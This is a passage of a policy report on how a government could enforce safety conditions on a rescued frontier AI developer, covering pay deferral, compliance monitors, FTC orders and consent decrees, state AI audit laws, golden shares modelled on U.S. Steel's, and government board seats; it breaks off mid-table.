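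An executive who owns 0.2 percent of the firm would receive $4 million of the $2 billion gain. If they earn $20 million a year and the agreement holds back $10 million of it each year until the end of year five, they would have $25 million at stake by month 30. A 50 percent chance of losing that pay is an expected loss of $12.5 million, about three times what they would gain. The account would hold $250 million for ten such executives, which is probably enough to deter them but far too little to deter the company.

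Holding pay back is easier than recovering it after an executive has spent it. The firm must also promise not to compensate executives for what they lose, or shareholders would again bear the penalty. Proving who approved a release could be difficult, but the executives who sign the quarterly list of models will already be on record. An executive who promptly reports someone else's breach should keep their pay, since the prospect of losing $25 million would otherwise give them a reason to stay silent.

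A company's buyer often pays out executives' deferred compensation when the sale closes. For the example firm, that would release the money in year four, when its safety duties might still have more than a year to run. The agreement should therefore put the money in an account that the government controls, so that neither the firm nor its buyer can release it early.

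## Compliance monitors and long-running orders

A penalty for breaking a rescue condition depends on someone finding the breach. Until month 24, the example firm's lender can send its own staff to check for breaches. After that, the government needs someone who still has a right to enter the building and whose reports reach an official who can act on them. American law offers several ways to arrange this, and people often confuse them.

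### Auditors, monitors, orders and decrees

A compliance monitor is an independent person or firm that checks whether a company keeps a particular agreement, usually after the company has done something wrong. Monitors often work on site for years, whereas auditors check a company against a standard at set times, such as once a year.

Agency orders and consent decrees can both require a company to hire an outside checker. A regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues an agency order, often because the company has agreed to it to settle a complaint. A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own order, so a judge can punish a breach as contempt. The company normally pays the checker in all four cases.

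| Arrangement | Who appoints the checker | Who reads the reports | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Usually the company | The company, and anyone a law or contract names | Whatever that law or contract provides |
| Compliance monitor | The government, or the company with its approval | The government, and usually the company | Prosecutors can revive the charges they had put aside |
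| Agency order | Usually the company, often with the agency's approval | The agency | The government sues for civil penalties |
| Consent decree | The court, or the two sides with its approval | The judge and both sides | Contempt of court |

In antitrust cases, Justice Department officials either choose the monitor or recommend one to the court or its probation office, according to Assefi's *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (2025). Most monitors' reports are either never published or published with heavy redactions, according to Gallo, Lynch and Tomy's *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (2023). By these definitions, OpenAI's embedded evaluators are closer to auditors, and the outsiders who check CFIUS agreements are closer to monitors.

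### Facebook's privacy order

FTC orders usually last twenty years, and court orders can last longer. In June 2026, the FTC asked a federal court to punish health claims that allegedly violated a 2005 order, according to the FTC's *Litigation Status Report* (2026).

Facebook, now Meta, has been under an FTC order since 2012. It had agreed in 2011 to settle allegations of unfair or deceptive practices, according to the court's history of the dispute in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. Outside assessors were supposed to review its privacy program regularly. In July 2019 the government sued Facebook for violating the order. Facebook settled for $5 billion, more than 80 times T-Mobile's record CFIUS fine, and accepted a stricter order, which took effect in 2020.

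The assessments evidently did not keep Facebook within the order for those seven years. One likely reason is that an assessor of a privacy program mostly tests the controls the company has written down. The company can pass every test while outsiders obtain data in a way those controls don't cover. The example firm's checker could make the same mistake by confirming that all 12 models on the firm's list were tested, without looking for a thirteenth. The checker therefore needs to search the computing records and talk to staff, as well as read the list.

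In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaching the stricter order too. It proposed to stop Meta from making money from minors' data and to limit its use of facial recognition, according to The Record's *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*. The proposal would also have barred Meta from launching new products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy program was sound, as MediaPost reported in *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.

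Meta had consented to the 2020 change but opposed this one. In June 2024, the agency's staff argued in *Complaint Counsel's Reply to Legal Issues* (FTC, 2024) that the statute did not require Meta's consent. At a hearing that November, Meta's lawyer argued that the commission could not modify the order this way even if every allegation were true (FTC, 2024). The commissioners concluded in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* that they had the authority to hold such proceedings.

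Meanwhile, Meta had asked a court to stop the proceeding. The trial judge ruled in November 2023 that he lacked jurisdiction. Meta appealed, and in March 2024 the D.C. Circuit refused to halt the FTC during the appeal. In a separate suit Meta had brought against the agency, the same appeals court called the dispute "the third round in a long-running interchange" (D.C. Circuit, 2024). In May 2025 the appeals court reversed the trial judge's ruling on jurisdiction. The 2020 court settlement had attached the details of the new FTC order, so the trial court kept jurisdiction over the order's enforcement, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2025).

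Under a new administration, the government has kept defending the FTC's power to modify its own orders. In April 2026 it argued that Meta had negotiated the settlement knowing that the law gave the commission this power, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026). Meta filed its last brief in May, and the FTC listed no ruling by the end of June, three years after the dispute reached court.

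A testing condition would include the power to block a release, and the FTC was trying to add a very similar power. Officials drafting a rescue should put that power in the original agreement, while the firm needs their money, because a healthy company can spend years resisting an attempt to add it later.

### Whether monitors change what companies do

Gallo and her colleagues have the best evidence on this question. They collected 193 agreements from 2001 to 2019 in which the Justice Department held off prosecuting a publicly listed company that promised to reform. Fifty-nine required a monitor. The researchers compared the change in the number of legal violations at those companies with the change at companies whose agreements didn't require one. They counted violations of all kinds, from bribery to pollution.

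Companies with a monitor committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than those without one while the monitor was on site. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level. Gallo and colleagues estimate that the reduction amounts to 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, but they apply the percentages to the average company's 46 violations over the entire sample period. A monitor is present for only part of that time, so the number prevented is probably smaller.

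Prosecutors tend to assign monitors to companies with more severe offenses, so the researchers matched companies with and without monitors on their finances, governance and the text of their agreements, and got similar results. They also considered whether regulators go easier on a company that has a monitor. Environmental inspections, at least, did not become less frequent. Some hidden difference between the two groups could still explain part of the result, and the researchers could not count violations that regulators never found.

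The improvement may have been shallow. The researchers used machine learning to measure how managers talked about ethics and compliance on calls with investors, and found that this talk also improved only while the monitor was there. The changes lasted longer when the monitor had done similar work before or stayed longer.

A rescue agreement should therefore keep the monitor for as long as the duties last. The agreements in the study ran for 30 months on average. If the example firm's monitor left after 30 months, that would be six months after the firm repaid the loan, when the government would have little other leverage over it.

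At the study's rates, even a monitor who stays may prevent only about two in ten violations. A monitor checking five or six specific AI duties might do better than one trying to reform an entire bank, but no comparable study covers AI developers.

Monitors sometimes find violations they were not assigned to look for. In 2005 the drugmaker Bristol-Myers Squibb avoided prosecution for conspiracy to commit securities fraud by signing an agreement that required it to accept a monitor, who could order any step he believed necessary to comply with the agreement. He reported to the Justice Department every quarter, and senior managers could read his reports only after the department reviewed them. As Gallo and colleagues recount, he uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, the chief executive lost his job, and the company pleaded guilty to making false statements to the government.

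A monitor at the example firm who finds an unreported break-in while checking the security of model weights should be able to report it. Companies call this kind of expansion "scope creep", and their objection is reasonable because they pay for the investigation. The rescue agreement could let the monitor follow evidence of a breach of any safety condition but leave tax and employment matters to the usual authorities.

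Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* reports that a monitor can cost tens of millions of dollars. Gallo and colleagues estimate the cost at about 2 percent of net income and found that companies with monitors produced fewer patents, even after the monitor left.

Prosecution may matter as well as monitoring. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of corporate prosecutions, found that companies with deferred or nonprosecution agreements were more likely to commit later regulatory violations than companies that had pleaded guilty. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of monitors, but it gives some reason to doubt that a promise to reform is enough to change a company.

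### The 2025 policy on monitors

The Justice Department's use of monitors has depended heavily on who is president. Under President Obama, about a third of its agreements required one. The first Trump administration cut back on monitors, and the department recommitted to them in 2021.

In May 2025 the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division narrowed the use of compliance monitors again (Galeotti, 2025, *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*). Prosecutors should now impose a monitor only when they can't expect the company to build an effective compliance program or prevent repeat misconduct without outside supervision, according to Mondaq's *Think Compliance Got Easier*. They must also limit the monitor's scope to reduce expense and disruption. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) adds that the memo introduced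 limits on costs and budgets, as well as regular meetings between the company, the monitor and the prosecutors.

Budgets and meetings would suit a rescue agreement too, because a monitor who can bill without limit has little reason to finish. The department also started reviewing all its existing monitorships to decide which were still necessary, which is more worrying for a long agreement. A rescue monitor whose job rested only on department policy could lose it in a similar review.

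### Why a rescue may not support a consent decree

A consent decree would give the monitor more protection, because the government couldn't end it without a judge's approval. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that a consent decree must resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction and fall within the general scope of the case. If the example firm has run out of money without breaking any law, the government has nothing to sue it for, so the two sides can't just ask a judge to turn their rescue agreement into a court order.

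The government and the firm could put the monitor in a contract instead of a court decree, but the contract would be harder to enforce. If the firm locked the monitor out in month 30, a decree would let the government ask the judge to hold the firm in contempt. Under a contract, the government would first have to sue and win an order to let the monitor in, and the firm would risk contempt only if it disobeyed that order. Winning the first order can itself be slow. In December 2023 the FTC sued 7-Eleven's owner for buying a fuel outlet without giving the notice that an earlier order required, and the final judgment came two years later. If an AI company used a model without giving required notice, the model could be obsolete before a case that long ended.

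An order agreed with an agency would work if the firm had broken the law. For instance, if it had deceived customers about its safety policy, the FTC could settle the case with an order that required a monitor. The government has continued to enforce such orders. In September 2025 it sued the business data company Dun & Bradstreet for violating one from 2022, and the court entered a settlement with a civil penalty less than four months later.

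A later commission could cancel an order because the complaint behind it was weak. Officials might be tempted to take that risk, since a firm that needs $30 billion would probably sign the order anyway. This happened to the FTC's order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool. In December 2024 the commission's outgoing majority approved an order that banned Rytr from offering any service for generating customer reviews. A year later, under a new chairman who had dissented, the commission set the order aside. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the new majority argued that the original complaint had never described a violation, and said it could not conceive of "any need to continue an order" without one.

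Congress could also create the monitor by statute, which requires no violation and no lawsuit. The law could set the monitor's term, access and funding, and the penalty for obstruction. Of the three substitutes, only this one would stop the firm and the administration from agreeing to abolish the post. An administration could still leave the post empty, as has happened with the permanent head of the government's testing center, so the law should specify who appoints a monitor if the president doesn't.

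### What the new AI audit laws provide

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Frontier model developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent auditor annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). That duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

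The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The law also requires a summary and a redacted report to be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft.

The example firm, with revenue of $20 billion, would need this audit whether or not the government rescued it. It would still need the audit after repaying the loan, and after the sale in year four if it kept its revenue, which is an advantage over a contract. But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the audit covers compliance with the law's safety framework requirements. As in California, a developer can rewrite its framework, so the auditor could approve a firm that weakened its framework and then followed it. The maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

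California regulates the auditors themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which sets out how outside organizations can check whether AI systems comply with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the register and face action by the attorney general. Registered firms may not retaliate against whistleblowing employees, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters.

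Rescue drafters could use both laws by requiring the example firm to choose its auditor from a government list drawn from California's register, and to have that auditor check the rescue conditions during the Illinois audit. This would be cheaper than two separate inspections. An annual visit is still a poor substitute for an on-site monitor, since the firm could use an untested model for most of a year between visits.

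### A breach in year 14

The testing clause drafted for the example firm ends after five years. Suppose instead that the firm had accepted safety duties and a monitor for twenty years. In year 14, after three or four presidential elections, the monitor reports that the firm has been using an untested model internally for four months. A new administration thinks the duties are holding back American AI and asks to end them.

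If the duties are in an FTC order, the commission can set the order aside when facts or law have changed or when the public interest requires it. It normally has to notify the company of the proposed change and allow 30 days for an answer. When the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, the company waived that right and no judge was involved. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the case as the agency's first action under the 2025 AI Action Plan. In that plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". An order based on a proven violation would be harder to set aside than Rytr's, but the commission has broad discretion over what the public interest requires, and an appeal is unlikely if the company is pleased with the result.

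The FTC has spent more than three years trying to tighten its order against Meta over the company's objections, but it canceled its order against Rytr, with Rytr's consent, in a six-page document. An order that depends on the agency's continued interest is therefore likely to weaken over time.

A consent decree would be harder to end. Under federal court rules, a judge can change or end a decree when keeping it in force is no longer fair. Since a 1992 Supreme Court decision, the side that wants a change has normally had to show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. The example firm might argue that testing designed for the models of 14 years ago no longer serves a purpose, and it could be right. But the monitor's report would count against the firm, because a company that has just broken the duty can hardly claim it no longer needs supervision.

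But if the government joined the firm's request, nobody in court would argue the other side. The judge could refuse the request or ask an outside lawyer to argue for keeping the decree, but many judges would hesitate to force the government to continue a case it no longer wants. Gallo and colleagues report that judges can reject deferred prosecution agreements but tend not to.

A contract would be the easiest to end, because the two sides could sign an amendment, as Intel and the Commerce Department did. They would not need a judge's approval or a change in circumstances. If the duties were in a statute, the administration would have to persuade Congress to repeal them, although it could decline to enforce them in the meantime.

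The penalty for the four months of breach could still apply after the duties end. But federal lawyers would have to collect it, and they would work for the administration that wanted to end the duties.

Outsiders could rarely enforce a rescue's conditions, because American courts generally don't let people enforce a government contract or decree just because they benefit from it. Illinois and New York also expressly bar private lawsuits under their AI laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, while California lets certain employees sue over retaliation. The Illinois attorney general could still act on a bad audit without federal permission, but only for a breach of Illinois law.

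The drafters of a rescue agreement could give other parties the power to enforce it from the start. States already join federal cases as parties. In December 2025, 21 states and the District of Columbia joined the FTC's lawsuit against Uber over its subscription service. The firm could make its safety promises to several states as well as to the federal government, which would give each state its own right to sue. The agreement would have to bar any amendment that removed a state's right to sue without that state's consent.

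The monitor should send each report to those states on the same day as to the federal agency, and publish a version without trade secrets 60 days later, so that an administration could not suppress the report. The firm could pay for all this in advance. At an assumed $20 million a year, a monitor would cost $400 million over twenty years, or 1.3 percent of the loan. State attorneys general also change with elections, so the drafters should choose states with different politics.

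## Golden shares and government equity stakes

A monitor can report that the example firm is about to release an untested model but cannot stop the release. A government that owns shares in the firm could try to stop it, and would keep those shares after the firm repaid its loan. What the government could block depends on the kind of shares it holds.

### Votes, warrants and vetoes

Suppose the example firm has one billion ordinary shares, and the government takes 50 million as part of the rescue. It then has 5 percent of the company and 5 percent of the votes. In month 20 the managers ask shareholders to approve a merger, which needs a majority of all shares. If other shareholders with 60 percent of the shares vote for it, the merger goes ahead whatever the government does. The government's votes would decide the outcome only if other shareholders with between 45 and 50 percent were in favor.

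Most decisions that matter for safety never reach the shareholders. Managers choose when to release a model, and investors may learn of the release from the news. A shareholder who dislikes the managers' choices can vote for different directors, but one with 5 percent of the votes would need support from many other shareholders to replace them.

Some shares carry the same claim on profits as voting shares but no votes. The government can also give up its votes by contract, as it largely did at Intel. Its warrants there carry no votes until it uses them to buy shares.

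A golden share carries a veto over listed decisions, whatever its economic value. Suppose the example firm issues one to the government, and its charter, the document that sets the company's basic rules, bars it from merging without the holder's consent. The government can then block a merger even if the owners of all one billion ordinary shares vote for it. Issuing another billion ordinary shares to new investors would dilute the government's 5 percent stake to 2.5 percent but leave its veto unchanged.

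A golden share gives its holder power only over the decisions listed in the company's charter. If the charter lists mergers but not model releases, the share gives the holder no say over releases.

### The U.S. Steel share

The federal government obtained its first golden share in June 2025, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*. Citing national security, President Biden had blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. President Trump reopened the case and approved the deal after the companies signed a mitigation agreement that included the share. The law firm Cravath, citing media reports, describes it as a single share of "Class G" stock (for gold) that pays nothing and that the government can't sell or transfer.

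The holder may appoint one director and can veto several kinds of decision. Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) lists them from the amended charter that the company filed with the securities regulator:

- changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving the company abroad
- closing, idling or selling production sites until the end of 2035, or until the end of 2027 for the Granite City works in Illinois
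- cutting employees' base salaries until the end of 2030
- reducing, waiving or delaying $10.8 billion of promised investment
- buying an American business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the U.S. Steel golden share perpetual, but several of its vetoes expire. From 2028, the holder will have no special power to keep the Granite City plant open. Anyone who copies the model for AI should check when each veto expires.

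The charter also treats the current president differently from his successors. While Trump is in office, the company needs written consent from him or someone he designates. Under any other president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce Departments, according to the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025). A White House official told CNBC that future presidents could also hold the veto themselves or designate someone, although the charter doesn't mention future presidents. The difference may be small in practice because both departments work for the president, as Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who used to serve on CFIUS, pointed out.

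Trump first kept the veto for himself. The president of the steelworkers' union complained that Trump had assumed "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation." In his *Letter of November 20, 2025* to the company, Trump passed the veto to William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department under secretary, and appointed another Commerce official, David Shapiro, to the board. Each keeps his role for as long as he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

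The one reported use of the golden share came in September 2025. U.S. Steel had told the 800 workers at Granite City that operations would end in November, though it planned to keep paying them. Lutnick learned of the plan, and the president used the share to stop it, according to Fortune (2025), which credits *The Wall Street Journal* with the story. A charter that mentioned only layoffs would not have covered this plan, because the workers would still have been paid, but U.S. Steel's charter also covers idling.

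It isn't clear that the government ever formally used its veto. The *Harvard Law Review* treats Granite City as an exercise of the veto. But at an event marking a year since the deal closed, a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had used the share, directly or indirectly. He said "a little bit", then indicated that it hadn't needed to because everyone had largely agreed, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. Two months earlier, U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, had said the share hadn't changed the company's strategy, according to Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026).

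The accounts are consistent if officials mentioned the veto and the company gave way. The golden share would then have succeeded. This would also show that a government can use a golden share to change a company's plans without leaving a public record. The lack of a record matters much more when the decision concerns a dangerous model.

The share has also had effects beyond the listed decisions. It complicated the steelworkers' 2026 contract talks with U.S. Steel and even with its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026).

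### Whether the model would transfer

A *Harvard Law Review* article defends golden shares as more flexible than ordinary mitigation agreements. An agreement usually sets fixed rules, whereas the holder of a golden share can hear the company's reasons and consent to something a fixed rule would have forbidden. The article also argues that the company owes the government, as a stockholder, something like a duty of loyalty. It concedes that golden shares suit only a middle range of risks, because they can't make a deal safe if it is too dangerous, and the prospect of government involvement may scare off useful investments that pose little danger.

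By that reasoning, a veto would suit an AI model whose risks the firm can reduce before release, but it would be a poor substitute for an outright ban on actions such as publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The U.S. Steel share also has stronger legal support than a rescue share would. Under the foreign investment statute, courts can't review the president's finding that a deal threatens national security. Even with that support, the political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman has called the government's options for enforcement relatively weak. In a domestic rescue, the law that funded the rescue would have to authorize officials to hold the share. The firm would at least have consented, since it would issue the share in exchange for the money.

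Governments can hold golden shares for decades. Britain has held special shares in the companies that are now BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce since it privatized them in the 1980s, mainly to prevent foreign control. In other cases, the European Court of Justice struck down several governments' golden shares because they restricted the movement of capital between member states. Part of the problem was that officials had broad discretion, so investors couldn't tell in advance when a government would refuse consent. European law would not apply to an American rescue, but an AI developer's investors would object to the same uncertainty.

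### OpenAI's 5 percent

Both main proposals for public ownership of American AI companies in 2026 concern ordinary equity, not golden shares. In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company. The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The structure under discussion reportedly involved a public wealth fund.

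OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that a financial interest in the company is the best way to give the public a share of AI's gains. That is a reasonable case for a dividend, but a 5 percent stake would do little for safety. It would not let the government stop a release, and, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out, it would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit one.

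A person familiar with the talks told Axios they were very preliminary. No agreement appears to have followed by early December. On December 1, Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a funding round of up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It names SoftBank and Sequoia Capital among the expected investors, but not the government. At that valuation, a 5 percent stake would be worth $62.5 billion.

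### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants the public to own ten times as much. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on June 18, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue. The tax would apply to data center, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics companies as well as model developers. A company that also runs other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days.

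The tax would require a company to issue new shares to the government. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so an investor who had owned 10 percent would be left with 5 percent. The rule would apply to every class of stock, so where founders control a company through shares with extra votes, the government would receive matching votes.

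A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and one would be an expert in AI safety. Sanders also wants the government to hold half the seats on each company's board, according to *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from his Senate office.

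With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder decision that needed a majority, but it couldn't pass one alone. To stop a model release, it would need to work through the board. The bill would require its directors to put public goals ahead of profit where the two conflict.

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should own part of the result and be able to slow the technology down. His office estimates the fund's initial value at $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 per American.

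The bill would give one shareholder half the votes at every large developer, which matters for safety. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because a pause by one company might only help less careful rivals. A common owner could ask all the developers to pause at once. But the bill also forbids the commission from using its votes to "coordinate" the companies' competitive conduct, and a joint pause might well count as coordination.

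American Action Forum considers such coordination a danger. It notes that federal law generally bars one person from serving on the boards of two competitors, and doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban when all the government's directors had the same goals. It also expects cronyism. Companies could use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, and suppliers might win business through White House contacts rather than the quality of their products.

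Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that the government can't stay neutral toward companies it partly owns, because it also "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, adds his objection to the comparison with Norway and Alaska, whose funds invest revenue from resources those governments already owned or controlled.

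That difference could also matter in court. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but not to refund a tax. Investors who lost half their ownership would probably argue that this tax was a taking, and the tax is unusual enough that the outcome is uncertain. A rescue mostly avoids the question because the firm agrees to issue the shares in exchange for money.

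The objection about speech applies to both proposals and to golden shares. Chatbots answer questions about elections, wars and the president, and an official with votes or a veto could ask for more favorable answers. Managers might comply even without a vote. The First Amendment limits such pressure, but to invoke it, a company would have to be willing to complain about its own shareholder.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Sanders would have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. If Trump then vetoed it, supporters would need up to 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, far more than the Democrats have. Trump has supported government stakes in companies, and his administration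 has bought into more than a dozen, but he has not endorsed taking half of an industry.

The bill also forbids using the fund's money to bail out AI companies. If the example firm failed, the government would already own half of it but would still need to find the $30 billion elsewhere.

### Four vetoes for a safety golden share

A golden share would fit a rescue better than either proposal if the government wants control over only a few dangerous decisions. The example firm would issue one share when it signed the rescue agreement. The share would pay nothing, and the government could not sell it.

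| Decision that needs consent | When the veto applies | What the firm can do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model or using it internally | The model scores 60 or more on the listed hacking test, or reaches the threshold for another listed danger, and the testers have not cleared it | Train it, test it in a closed environment, and release weaker models |
| Transferring model weights | Any sale, license, publication or outside storage of the weights of a model above a threshold | Sell access through its own service, and keep copies with a host that has accepted SL3 |
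| Weakening the safety framework | Any higher threshold, dropped safeguard or new reading of an existing threshold | Tighten the framework at once |
| Change of control | A merger, a sale of most of the firm's assets, or a buyer reaching 25 percent of the votes | Refinance its debt, and let investors trade smaller holdings |

The first veto is deliberately narrow. The holder can't block a model that scores 40, or one that scores 80 and has passed its tests. Without that limit, a political appointee could block any product launch.

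Changing the charter provisions that create the golden share must also require the government's consent. Otherwise, the other shareholders could vote to remove the vetoes. The list of actions that require consent must cover subsidiaries and sister companies, as a clawback clause must. If the firm is itself a subsidiary, its parent should sign the same terms.

Timing matters more for a model than for a steelworks because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a court can undo an unauthorized merger and a furnace can usually restart. The charter should therefore require 45 days' notice of any listed decision, the same period as for testing, so that the government has time to seek a court order. The monitor would also need to watch for unannounced decisions.

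Suppose the firm finishes a model in month 26, two months after it repaid the loan. The model scores 80, and outsiders have broken through its safeguards. The government, which holds the golden share, could still refuse consent if the agreement said that repayment did not cancel the share. The veto on transferring a particular model's weights could end sooner, when the firm's duty to guard those weights ends.

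Flexibility would help if a group of hospitals wanted to use the same model to look for weaknesses in their own networks. A fixed rule would forbid the sale until the testers cleared the model, but the golden share's holder could allow 20 named hospitals to use it for three months, with the firm logging every query.

### Why a veto can't fund research

A veto can only block a proposed action, so the example firm can comply with all four vetoes and still spend nothing on safety research.

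The holder of U.S. Steel's golden share can veto any reduction or delay in the $10.8 billion investment that Nippon promised in the mitigation agreement. The veto only prevents the company from changing that promise, and the holder could not have ordered the investment if Nippon had not promised it.

Granite City shows the same limit. The government reportedly stopped U.S. Steel from ending work at the plant in autumn 2025. U.S. Steel then restarted a furnace there that had been idle since 2023, citing rising customer demand, according to SteelOrbis' *US Steel talebi karşılamak için Granite City’deki yüksek fırınını iki yılın ardından*. The company may also have wanted to please the government, but no veto in the charter could have compelled the restart.

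The example firm's agreement could combine a promise with a veto in the same way. The firm would promise 5 percent of its compute to safety research, and the holder could veto any decision to lower that figure. The veto would stop the board from openly cutting it to 3 percent. It would not stop managers from keeping the target but turning down the research team's requests for chips, as OpenAI's managers reportedly did with the Superalignment team, because that requires no board vote. In those cases, the government would still have to rely on the auditor and the payment for a shortfall.

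### A holder who never objects

Suppose the example firm asks for consent 12 times in five years and gets it every time. The holder may have been lazy or too friendly with the managers, or the firm may have proposed only sensible things because it knew it had to ask. Lutnick described the government's approach to U.S. Steel as "noses in, fingers out", and a good holder might describe its own approach the same way.

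How much harm a golden shareholder can do by failing to act depends on the wording of the company's charter. If the charter lets the firm proceed unless the holder objects, a decision can go through without any review. U.S. Steel's charter instead requires the holder's written consent, according to S&P Global, so the firm can't proceed until the holder responds. This is safer for the public, but it could delay a recovering firm if the holder is slow to respond.

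If the government doesn't answer the example firm's request to release a model, the release should stay blocked, because the veto applies only to models above a danger threshold that have not passed their tests. Unanswered requests to transfer weights or weaken the framework should also stay blocked. If a request for a change of control goes unanswered for 30 days, it could pass to a second official, who would have ten days to decide. A buyer with financing in place can't wait indefinitely, and a lost sale could put the firm back in trouble.

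The golden share's holder should publish each request, the answer and the reasons within ten days of the decision, leaving out details that would help an attacker. This would make the holder easier to judge. Congress could see, for example, that an official had approved 12 requests in a row, and could compare the reasons with the testers' reports. The main gap would be informal deals. Lutnick said that when something comes up, U.S. Steel's chief executive can call him or have a 30-second conversation with the president. To address this, the example firm's charter should say that a consent has no effect until it is in writing and public.

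### A holder who trades the veto

An official can misuse a veto by refusing consent or by granting it. Suppose the firm wants to merge with a harmless software company, and the official refuses until the firm's chatbot stops repeating an unflattering story about the president. In month 30, the firm asks to release the model that failed its safeguard tests, and the official consents after the firm promises to build a data center in a state that the president's party needs to win.

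Fixed purposes would help in the merger case. The charter could let the holder refuse only to prevent a listed danger or to keep the safety conditions in force, and let the firm ask a court to overrule any other refusal. The firm would have a strong reason to sue and could use the holder's published reasons as evidence. A company that depends on government contracts may still choose to change the chatbot rather than sue.

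The improper consent is harder to prevent, because the only people who know about the bargain benefit from it. Limiting the holder to fixed purposes does little, since the holder will write that the release serves national security, and it may be impossible to prove that the data center had anything to do with the decision.

The charter could bar anyone from consenting to a general release until the testers had cleared the model. The official could then not trade early consent for the data center. The holder would keep some discretion over small, supervised uses such as the hospitals', with a limit on the number of customers. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes a golden share attractive, but a corrupt bargain would do the most harm if it led to a general release.

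An independent holder would protect both kinds of decision. Sanders's commission offers a partial model, with members from both parties and at least one who knows about AI safety. Its independence would depend on whether the president could dismiss members at will. If he could, the list from Congress would limit his choice of replacements, but he could still threaten sitting members with dismissal.

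A trust might work better for a single company. Three trustees could hold the golden share for a fixed term. The government could remove them only for misconduct, and their pay would be set aside when the deal is signed. The trustees could not own shares in AI companies or take a job with the firm for some years afterwards. Because they would not face election, they would have less reason than elected officials to give up a veto in exchange for a data center.

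The trustees' independence makes them hard to replace if they make a bad decision. They might also defer to the firm, whose engineers know far more about its models than they do, or refuse everything risky because nobody would blame them for lost revenue. The requirement to publish reasons and the right to go to court should therefore apply to trustees too. Like the monitor's post, the trust would need a rule for vacancies. If one trustee resigned and the president named no successor within 60 days, the remaining two could choose one.

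## Directors appointed by the government

A director can learn of a decision while managers are still choosing between options, earlier than the holder of a golden share, who learns of it when the firm asks for consent. A rescue agreement could therefore let the government appoint one of the example firm's ten directors. How much that helps depends on what the director may see and decide, and what the director may tell officials.

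### Four kinds of seat

A government director is a full board member whom the government chooses under the rescue agreement. David Shapiro, the Commerce official on U.S. Steel's board, holds a similar seat. An independent director has no job at the company and no other tie that could affect their judgment. An observer attends meetings and reads the board's papers but can't vote. A security director sits on the board of an American defense contractor with foreign owners and helps keep those owners away from classified information. The owners typically propose candidates, and the Defense Department must approve them.

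| Seat | May see | May decide | May tell the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government director | Whatever other directors see | One vote | Ordinarily, only what the company allows |
| Independent director | Whatever other directors see | One vote | Ordinarily, only what the company allows |
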